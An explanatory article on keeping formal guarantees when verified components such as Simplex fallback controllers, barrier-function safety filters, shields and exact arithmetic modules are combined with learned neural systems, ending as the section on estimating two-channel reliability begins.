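# Embedding verified components inside learned AI systems without losing guarantees

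## What does a guarantee cover when a verified component joins a learned system?

A verified component is software, hardware or a set of neural-network weights for which someone has proved a stated property. Engineers sometimes build such components into larger systems whose other parts are learned from data and have no proved properties. For example, a car might steer with a neural network and brake with a small verified program, or a language model might send arithmetic to an exact calculator. Engineers hope the proof makes the whole system more trustworthy, but how much it does so depends mostly on how the parts are connected.

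### Control, proof and testing

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures something, called the controlled system, and acts on it to keep it behaving as intended. A thermostat controls a room, and an autopilot controls an aircraft. The state of the controlled system is a list of numbers that, together with what the controller does next, is enough to predict what happens next. For a simple pendulum, those numbers are its angle and how fast the angle is changing.

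A specification is a precise written statement of what a part must do. A formal proof derives the specification step by step from a description of the part and a list of assumptions, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, usually checks every step. Testing means running the part on chosen inputs and looking at the results. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests cover a finite set of runs, while verification reasons about a space of behaviours that may be infinite. A proof can therefore establish the absence of bugs and not just their presence. The seL4 project, which makes an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, explains the advantage in this way.

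The difference matters most for rare errors. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 long additions and multiplications. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right, and its three wrong answers, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, looked just like the right ones. That score is good evidence about the average problem but gives no assurance about the next one, and passing more tests would not make the model a verified component.

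### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Even a small language model such as Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 873 million. The network's input is a set of numbers, such as pixel values or codes for words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and applies a simple fixed function, and the last layer outputs numbers.

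Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training runs the network on example data and scores the output with a single number, the loss, which is high when the output is bad. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a trained network, with new data and usually a narrower purpose. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from this process and that nobody has proved correct. The update rule applies to weights covered by a proof in the same way as to any others.

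### A guarantee is a conditional statement

A guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". Verification researchers write it as a contract, a pair (A, G). In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), A lists the assumptions about a component's inputs, and G lists the properties its outputs must have whenever A is true. *Pacti* (2023) requires a component to deliver G in any environment that meets A.

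*ScenicProver* (2025), which applies contracts to systems with learned parts, counts a run as satisfying the contract exactly when A ⇒ G is true of that run, where A is the assumptions and G is the guarantee. An implication with a false left-hand side is true, so a run in which the assumptions fail satisfies the contract whether or not the guarantee holds. For example, a brake controller proven to stop the car on dry road still satisfies its contract when the car slides across ice.

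Suppose a calculator has been proven to display the sum of any two whole numbers someone enters. The proof doesn't cover whether the person typed 59 when the bill read 95, or whether they copied down the figure on the display.

Sketchpad is a real case of this, with a language model in the role of the calculator. Its model does arithmetic the way a child does it on squared paper. A conventional program shows the model three cells of a sheet, the model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program writes these down and moves along. Nothing else passes from one step to the next, so the model can only ever meet 2,446 different views, and Mohsenvand checked them all. A Lean proof then extends the result from single steps to calculations of any length, provided that the surrounding program presents only views from the list. (That program is ordinary code, without a Lean proof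 of its own.)

For longer problems that chain several calculations together, Mohsenvand proved a bound on the chance of error:

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(wrong table) + P(wrong transcription) + P(wrong combination)

A wrong table means that a procedure computes something other than the intended function. A wrong transcription means that the calculation received the wrong numbers, and a wrong combination means that the results were mishandled afterwards. The check on the 2,446 views eliminates the first error but doesn't reduce the other two, which can be large. A conversational version of the model mistranslates about 7% of word problems when turning them into calculations, and the sheet then gives the correct answer to the wrong calculation.

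G may also specify the wrong behavior, which careful work on the rest of the system can't fix. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a "provably correct" function called `inc`, for increment, that subtracts one. The properties proved of it don't include adding one.

### Three places for a verified component

A verified component can sit outside the network and override its output. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), a neural network drives either a pole balanced on a rotating arm or a small rover, and a monitor switches to a simpler controller when the state looks dangerous. In this design, known as the Simplex architecture, the network is assumed to be untrustworthy, so the safety argument doesn't rely on any claim about its weights. For the pole, stability theory gives a region of states from which the simpler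 controller can recover. The rover's hazards are harder to put into equations, so its monitor uses a "safety envelope" of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. The fallback controller in a Simplex architecture can be verified or merely tested.

It can also sit inside the network as a fixed layer, with no weights for training to adjust. In Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, an ordinary network produces a raw output, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest point in a set C of permitted outputs:

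y = the point z in C that minimises ‖z − y_raw‖²

C might contain the plans that respect the limits of a power grid or a vehicle. The set has to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The layer finds the nearest point in C by repeated approximation. After finitely many rounds, its output satisfies the equality constraints exactly, but it is guaranteed to satisfy the inequalities only to within an error that depends on the number of rounds.

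The last option is to write the component into the network's weights. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculated weights that carry out exact arithmetic and added them to existing language models without any training. In IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, this added 1.33 million non-zero weights to the original 3.66 billion. Weights calculated from a program in this way form a compiled module, and the trained network around them is the host model. Sketchpad also does arithmetic in its weights, but Mohsenvand trained them first and checked them afterwards, which shows that a verified component can be learned.

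### Four conditions for the guarantee to reach the whole system

A component's guarantee becomes a fact about the larger system when four things are true:

- The component is unchanged, so that the part now running is the one the proof describes.
- Its inputs are valid: they fall in the range that the proof assumes, and they mean what the specification takes them to mean.
- Its output decides what happens.
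- Its assumptions about the world are true.

The guarantee A ⇒ G means that if the assumptions A hold, the component's output satisfies G. If the component has changed since it was verified, this may be true only of the old version. A holds when the inputs are valid and the assumptions about the world are true. But G covers only the component's output, so it guarantees something about the system's behaviour only if that output determines the behaviour. Zheng and colleagues, working on vehicles and drones, similarly argue that a local guarantee is meaningful only if something establishes its assumptions and the signals between parts keep their meaning.

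Which conditions are hard to meet depends on where the component sits. A fallback controller sits outside the network, so training doesn't change it, and it is wired to override the network's output. The hard parts are measuring the state correctly and having the right model of the physics. For a compiled module inside the network, all four conditions are hard to meet.

Keeping a component unchanged, or checking it again after each change, takes little effort when the check is finite. Mohsenvand trained the Sketchpad model further to make it conversational, mixed arithmetic views into every training step, and required all 2,446 to pass again at the end of each stage. The full check takes three and a half minutes on a laptop, but few proofs can be rechecked that quickly.

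Checking that inputs are valid is harder, because an input can have the right format and the wrong meaning. A distance of 12 passes every format check whether the sender meant metres or feet. Zheng and colleagues worry especially about the step that turns camera data into symbols such as "pedestrian, left, moving", where an error can fit the required syntax and still ruin all the reasoning that follows.

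A correct output from the component should decide the outcome, but language models routinely break this condition. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models that write and run Python code while working on mathematics problems. In every pairing of four models with four datasets, at least 15% of the wrong answers came after the code had returned the right result and the model had answered with its own figure instead. Adding a calculator can even make a model less accurate overall. On one set of word problems in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a Llama 3.2 model with a calculator gained 10 correct answers but lost 219 that it had got right without one.

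The best-documented list of assumptions about the world belongs to an operating system, seL4. The assumptions in its *What the Proofs Assume* include that the hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that devices that write directly to memory don't misbehave. The page also says that even mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world. Bugs do occur in code that proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a compression program with Lean proofs on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find a crash in a file-reading module that had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every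 compiled Lean program relies on.

A guarantee also assumes that the proof checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in Lean that let a bogus short proof of the theorem appear checked. The Lean developers have since fixed it. Computer Things and the seL4 page both rank checker bugs among the least likely ways for verified software to go wrong, so it is probably right to worry about the inputs first.

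### Three threats

Gradient interaction is the effect that a verified component and gradient-based training have on each other. Training can change the weights of a compiled module, which breaks the condition that the component is unchanged. It can also leave the module intact while the surrounding layers learn to bypass it, so that the module's output no longer affects what the system does.

The verified part also changes how the rest of the network learns. Suppose a fixed layer forces every output into the range 0 to 1, and the network proposes 3 when the best answer is 0.5. The layer outputs 1, as it would if the network proposed 2.9. The loss therefore doesn't change, the gradient is zero, and training gets no signal to lower the proposal. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this gradient saturation and designed a layer to avoid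 it. *DiffSlack* (2026) presents much the same filtering as a benefit, because its layer suppresses the part of the gradient that points across the boundary of the permitted set and keeps the part that runs along it, which steers training towards permitted directions. Both descriptions can be right. The filtering does little harm if the best answer lies on the boundary, but if it lies well inside, the network loses the part of the gradient it needs to get there. The guarantee on the output holds in both cases, so any harm is to the training of the learned part.

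Interface drift is a change in what the signals between learned and verified parts mean, or in how the parts encode them, while the verified part stays the same. Drift in the verified part's inputs breaks the condition that those inputs be valid. Drift in its outputs causes the learned part to misinterpret correct results, so they no longer determine what the system does. One version of Sah's module wrote its answers one digit at a time into a host model that normally handles digits in groups of up to three. The host's score on 60 school word problems fell from 68.33% to 36.67%, although the module had computed the exact result for 18 of the 19 newly wrong answers. Writing the digits in the host's own grouping brought the score back to 70% or more. That mismatch was there from the start, but retraining a host could presumably create the same problem with a module that used to be compatible.

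Guarantee erosion is the loss of a guarantee in practice because one of its assumptions no longer holds. Usually the failed assumption is about the world, though drifting inputs can also cause erosion. The proof remains valid, so rereading it won't reveal the loss. Sketchpad's guarantee, for instance, depends on the network's internal numbers staying close to the ones Mohsenvand checked. The margin, which is the right output's lead over its nearest rival, must stay above zero. Storing an early version of the model in a compressed 4-bit format moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which turns a right digit into a wrong one. Mohsenvand therefore ran the check on the laptop that would run the model. A different graphics chip needs the full check again, but by default the software repeats only the tenth of it with the smallest margins.

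## How can a simple verified controller keep an unverified one safe?

The idea behind the Simplex architecture is older than today's neural networks. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust, and proposed using a simple, dependable subsystem to recover from the failures of a complex one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify. Suppose another program is much faster, but nobody has managed to prove it correct. Sha runs the fast program inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items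 instead. The output is always correct, whatever method the fast program uses.

A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell at the time whether turning the wheel by two degrees is correct. Sha instead checks a weaker condition, that the fallback could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If so, the command is safe to carry out, even if it is a mistake.

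### Two controllers and a decision module

At every step, the learned controller proposes a command, and a decision module either passes it on or hands control to the simple verified controller. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

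Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and its secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states where the secondary one could keep it stable. Sha trusts the older laws because they are simple and had been in use for over 25 years, so they are very well tested, though not verified.

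The decision module has to identify which states the fallback can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit at that moment. The recoverable set, R, contains admissible states from which the fallback keeps the system in R forever. Inertia can make an admissible state unrecoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but it can no longer stop in time.

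The safety argument is a short induction with three assumptions:

- The system starts in R.
- From any state in R, a step under the fallback ends in R.
- The decision module lets the learned controller act only when the step is certain to end in R.

Suppose the system is in R at step k. Either the learned controller acts, and the third assumption puts the system in R at step k + 1, or the fallback acts, and the second assumption does the same. Since the system started in R, it is in R at every step, and every state in R is admissible. (A full proof also has to cover the moments between steps.)

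The safety proof requires no assumptions about the learned controller, so the system stays safe even if that controller outputs random numbers. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change the learned controller without repeating the proof. Engineers can even retrain it while the system runs, as in a variant called Neural Simplex.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the system is safe only if the fallback and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the software shares one computer, a learned controller that crashes the operating system could also stop the fallback. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always runs on time. A fallback built directly into a programmable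 chip is immune to operating-system faults.

### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a learned driver is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The fallback is a verified braking program that slows the car at 6 m/s². The decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learned driver can at worst accelerate at 3 m/s².

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from speed v needs v²/12 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall in metres, the recoverable set is therefore

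R = all states with d ≥ v²/12

Braking keeps the car in this set because, after t seconds, it has reduced both the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by vt − 3t² metres.

At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 33.33 m. The decision module has to act earlier than that, because the learned driver would keep control until the next check. In 0.1 seconds of full acceleration the car travels

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m

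and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/12 = 34.34 m to stop. The learned driver may continue only if at least 2.015 + 34.34, or about 36.4 m, remain.

Suppose exactly 36.4 m remain and the learned driver accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the car is 34.385 m from the wall and moving at 20.3 m/s. Accelerating for another step and then braking to a stop would require 37.4 m, so the fallback takes over and stops the car about 4 cm short of the wall.

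The 3 m between 33.33 and 36.4 m allow for whatever the learned driver might do next. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a common technique, which shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step. In Hobbs and colleagues' algorithm, the decision module instead predicts where the proposed command would lead. If the learned driver proposes to coast at 20 m/s, it may continue with only about 35.3 m remaining, which is 2 m to coast for one time step plus 33.33 m to stop. Both versions depend on the brakes delivering 6 m/s², which they may not do on a wet road.

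### Computing the recoverable set

For the car, one line of algebra gives the recoverable set. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a system with friction. It is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If the function V always falls, a system that starts with V ≤ 1 can never reach a state where V is greater than 1. Hobbs and colleagues work through an example that behaves like a weight on a damped spring. Its position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Under the fallback, x₁ changes at rate x₂, and x₂ changes at rate −x₁ − x₂. Their function is

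V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

and working out its rate of change gives −0.2x₁² − 2x₂². This is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre, so V does always fall. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the square of permitted states. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, and the largest possible recoverable set is bigger than that.

For linear systems, standard software can find such ellipses. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) gives a method for choosing the fallback and the ellipse together. The aim is the largest region that the fallback can keep the system in, with V required to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step so that the system recovers before a deadline. For nonlinear systems, a suitable V is often hard to find, and an ellipse may fit the true set poorly.

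The other main method, reachability analysis, starts from a small region of states, such as a box, and calculates a tube containing every state the system could pass through under the fallback. If the tube avoids all hazards and ends inside a set already known to be safe, every state in the original box is recoverable. The calculation rounds outwards at each step so that the tube contains every possible path. These rounding errors build up, which researchers call the wrapping effect, and a tube that has grown too wide may touch a hazard that no real path would reach.

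In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They found an ellipse around the path in which the fallback provably settles down, then divided the remaining states into cells and calculated a 3.5-second tube from each one. If a tube stayed within the limit and entered the ellipse, its cell joined the recoverable set. Otherwise, the program split the cell and tried again, down to a minimum size. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. The robot only has to look up the results, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

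Musau and colleagues do the calculation while the vehicle is moving. Their one-tenth-scale racing car computes a tube of boxes containing every path it could take over the next short period if the current command stays fixed. If the tube touches an obstacle, the car switches to the safety controller. The first boxes are rough but leave out no possible path, and they get tighter if the processor has time for another pass.

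### What caution costs

A recoverable set that is too small is still safe, but the fallback takes over more often than necessary. If the engineers in the wall example could prove only 4 m/s² of braking, the same calculation would require 53.5 m at 20 m/s. The fallback would take over from the learned driver 17 m earlier, even if the real brakes were unchanged.

Jäger and colleagues reduced this drawback in two ways. They calculated a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature, because a set that has to work on every possible bend is smaller than one for the bends just ahead. They also used two fallbacks. One could recover from more states, and the other drove faster, so the robot could start recovering with the first and finish with the second. In simulation, combining the fallbacks let the unverified controller drift slightly farther from the path before a fallback took over,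 an average of 0.44 m compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for each fallback alone.

When a human is in charge, an overly cautious safety controller can make a system less safe, because the human may turn it off. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre (roll the wings level, then pull up) and starts it when that path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in 1995 researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off.

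Too little caution is worse, and the amount needed depends on how well the equations describe the machine. Jäger and colleagues tested their decision module by reversing the unverified controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and it never strayed more than 0.982 m. In a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels, the same look-ahead let it stray by up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, the largest deviation was 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the fallback and the curve. Only a look-ahead of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every test.

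Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban course with a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs, with about one brief intervention per run. However, they chose the look-ahead by trial and error rather than deriving it from the proof, so the real robot's safety has been tested but not verified. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the equations, which could replace the tuning with a proved bound.

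### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans instead of proving the fallback

Some good fallback controllers are too complex to verify. For example, a controller that keeps fifteen aircraft apart might well be a neural network or a large optimisation program. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that the fallback doesn't have to be verified in advance if the decision module checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it.

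The system always keeps one safe plan in storage. Each control step then works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The unverified fallback extends it into a plan, a list of commands that starts with the proposed one and tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the model includes uncertainty, it uses reachability analysis instead.
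4. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If not, the old plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list.

A plan is permanently safe if every state it leads to is admissible, including those that follow if the system repeats the last command forever. For the car, a plan might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop and stay there". If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 36.4 m from the wall, this plan passes the check, and the car accelerates. A tenth of a second later, no plan that begins with further acceleration can pass, so the car carries out the rest of the stored plan and brakes.

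The proof shows by another induction that, at each step, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. Carrying out its first command leaves a shorter plan that is permanently safe from the next state, and only another permanently safe plan can replace it. If the system starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, the system is safe whatever the two controllers do. It stays safe when the fallback finds no new plan or the check takes too long, because it can keep following the old plan. The learned controller can take over again as soon as a new plan passes the check.

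A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second one, about what they call transparency. They showed that the learned controller's commands always go through if the controller only proposes commands from which a safe plan exists, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real planners miss some safe plans, so this is an ideal that a good design can approach.

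The hardest test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks for collision avoidance, designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet, and formed a roundabout-like pattern, although nobody had programmed them to do so. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and fly much straighter routes.

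The method still requires proof that the decision module is correct, that its model matches the real system, and that the final state of a plan is safe forever. For the F-16s, the last of these follows from geometry, because two aircraft flying straight at constant speed keep moving apart once they have started to. Uncertainty is also harder to handle, because a stored list of commands doesn't react to new measurements. When Mehmood and colleagues added sensor errors to a simulation of seven robots, the regions where each robot might be grew steadily over the length of the plan, though computing them took only about 2 milliseconds.

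### Correcting the command with a barrier function

Both designs so far give full control to either the learned controller or the verified one. A safety filter can instead change the learned controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. The best-known kind uses a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to cruise control and lane keeping.

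A barrier function h gives every state a safety margin, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as well, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. In the usual form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the state x changes at rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command. The inequality becomes

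∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each of the state's numbers. Among all the commands that satisfy this and that the motors or brakes can deliver, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. If the proposal already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality in every state.

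The car's spare distance, h = d − v²/12, works as a barrier function. If the car has acceleration a, the rate of change of h is −v(1 + a/6), and the inequality becomes

a ≤ 6(αh/v − 1)

Full braking, a = −6, always satisfies it. The table gives the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each method allows at 20 m/s. The car can't accelerate faster than 3 m/s² in any case.

| Distance to wall | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 5 | Simplex |
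|---|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 53.3 m | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 43.3 m | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| 39.3 m | −4.2 | +3 | +3 |
| 37.3 m | −4.8 | 0 | +3 |
| 35.3 m | −5.4 | −3 | −6 |
| 33.3 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A small α makes the car slow down early and gently. With a large α, the learned driver keeps control for longer and the car then brakes harder, much as it would under Simplex.

Computers update commands at intervals, so the rule also has a version for separate time steps. It requires the next margin to be at least (1 − s) times the current one, where 0 < s ≤ 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes s as a tuning knob. At s = 1, the rule only requires the next state to be in the safe set, which is the same test a Simplex decision module applies.

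Finding a suitable h is the hard part, for the same reasons that recoverable sets are hard to compute. When a filter has several rules, they can also conflict. If a truck close behind the car made it unsafe to brake harder than 4 m/s², and the wall required 5 m/s², no command would satisfy both. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive conditions that rule out such conflicts, but only for linear systems.

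A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from doing its job. Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a round pillar and its controller always steers straight towards the goal. At the pillar, the smallest safe correction removes the robot's forward motion, and since it has no sideways motion, it stops there permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle forever or move away without limit. One remedy, in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026), is to design the main controller so that the filter never has to act. This is hard to do when the main controller is a neural network.

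### Shields for rules about sequences of events

Some safety rules concern the order of events, which a margin like h doesn't easily express. For example, a lift must never move while its doors are open, and after a fault its motor must stay off until someone resets it. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". A shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a temporal-logic rule. It is built automatically from the rule and a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, often use "shield" more loosely for any safety mechanism that is active during training.

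To build a shield, software first turns the rule into a small state machine that records the relevant history, such as whether a fault has yet to be reset. It combines this with a finite-state model of the system and deletes every state that breaks the rule. It then repeatedly deletes any state where every available action might lead to a deleted state, until there are none left to delete. The remaining states are a recoverable set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in that set.

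Suppose a car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it the same, and then it moves as many squares as its new speed. With no free squares left and a speed of 2, the car can slow only to 1, so it crashes, and this state is deleted in the first round. With two free squares and a speed of 3, the car can slow to 2, but that uses up both squares and leads to the state deleted in the first round, so this state is deleted in the second. With three free squares and the same speed, the car can still stop, so the state remains.

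This procedure needs no Lyapunov function and can handle complicated rules, but it is impractical for large systems. The simulation of fifteen F-16s has 240 variables, and with only ten values for each there would be 10²⁴⁰ states to check. This kind of shield can also only enforce rules that a single step can break, so it can prevent a collision but can't ensure that the car eventually arrives.

### Switching, correcting and chattering

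A system can switch rapidly back and forth between its controllers, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the car is 36.3 m from the wall at 20 m/s, just too close for the learned driver to continue. The fallback brakes for 0.1 seconds, which leaves the car 34.33 m away at 19.4 m/s. The learned driver needs only 34.30 m at that speed, so it regains control and accelerates, then loses control again at the next check. In 0.3 seconds the acceleration has gone from −6 to +3 and back to −6 m/s². The car is safe throughout, but the repeated changes in acceleration wear out machinery and are unpleasant for passengers.

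The usual remedy is to make it harder for the learned controller to regain control than to lose it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time. Musau and colleagues switch back only after the learned controller has behaved safely for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds. Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is well inside the ellipse around its path. All three methods reduce the time the learned controller is in control.

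Researchers disagree about whether safety filters avoid chattering. Hobbs and colleagues write that small, smooth corrections eliminate it, though they take more computation. Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the main drawbacks of filters and chose Simplex partly for that reason. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth in theory may not be smooth on a computer that updates at intervals. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) traces chattering and departures from the safe set to states in which the command temporarily drops out of the filter's inequality.

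The car has such a state. When it is standing still, v is zero, so the rate of change of h is zero whatever the acceleration, and the filter allows any command. If the car is 1 cm from the wall and the learned driver accelerates at 3 m/s², the car hits the wall before the next update, by which time it would have travelled 1.5 cm. A filter that adjusted the command continuously would have intervened as soon as the car began to move. A Simplex decision module that predicts the state one full step ahead would also have intervened. The paper's solution is to use several barrier functions together and to limit the time between updates.

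A third option is to blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the danger grows. This makes the transition smooth, but Jäger and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove safe because the two controllers can cancel each other out. For example, if one steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

Correction suits a system that can adjust its command by small amounts and has a reliable barrier function. Switching is easier to apply when nobody can find such a function but a safe manoeuvre is known, such as pulling over or circling. Switching also has an advantage when a calculation fails, since Black-Box Simplex still has its stored plan. A filter whose rules conflict has no command to give, and Mehmood and colleagues point out that this can make the system unsafe. A designer could combine the two methods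 by using a filter for everyday corrections and keeping a checked plan ready for when the filter finds no answer.

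## How much safer does a verified fallback make the whole system?

A Simplex proof shows that the system stays safe if certain assumptions hold. An assumption may be false, or the specification may contain a mistake, so anyone deciding whether to put the system on the road also needs an estimate of how often it will fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to calculate one.

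The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems, or channels, for shutting down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was instead required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel can shut the reactor down alone, so the reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand.

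### The two-channel bound

Suppose two teams separately write shutdown programs, and each program fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 1 in a million. Experiments have shown that assuming independence is unsafe, because some demands are hard for everybody. For example, suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the others. Each program still fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if all their failures were independent.

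Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple channel is to contain any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, instead of how often it fails. They call a channel with no such fault "perfect" and one that may have none "possibly perfect".

Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system is safe if the complex channel works, and also if the simple channel is perfect. It can fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect:

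P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p × q

The first step is cautious because it treats an imperfect channel as useless, although a channel with one obscure fault would still handle most demands. The second step multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the events are independent. They are independent once p and q are known, because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the current demand. A demand that makes the complex channel fail is therefore no evidence of a fault in the simple one.

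If the complex channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the simple channel has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of demands. This figure is an average over two very different possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case the calculation treats the system as no better than the complex channel alone. Copies of a program share its faults, so a manufacturer that installs the same fallback software in 10,000 cars will have either no faulty cars or 10,000.

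### Where the two probabilities come from

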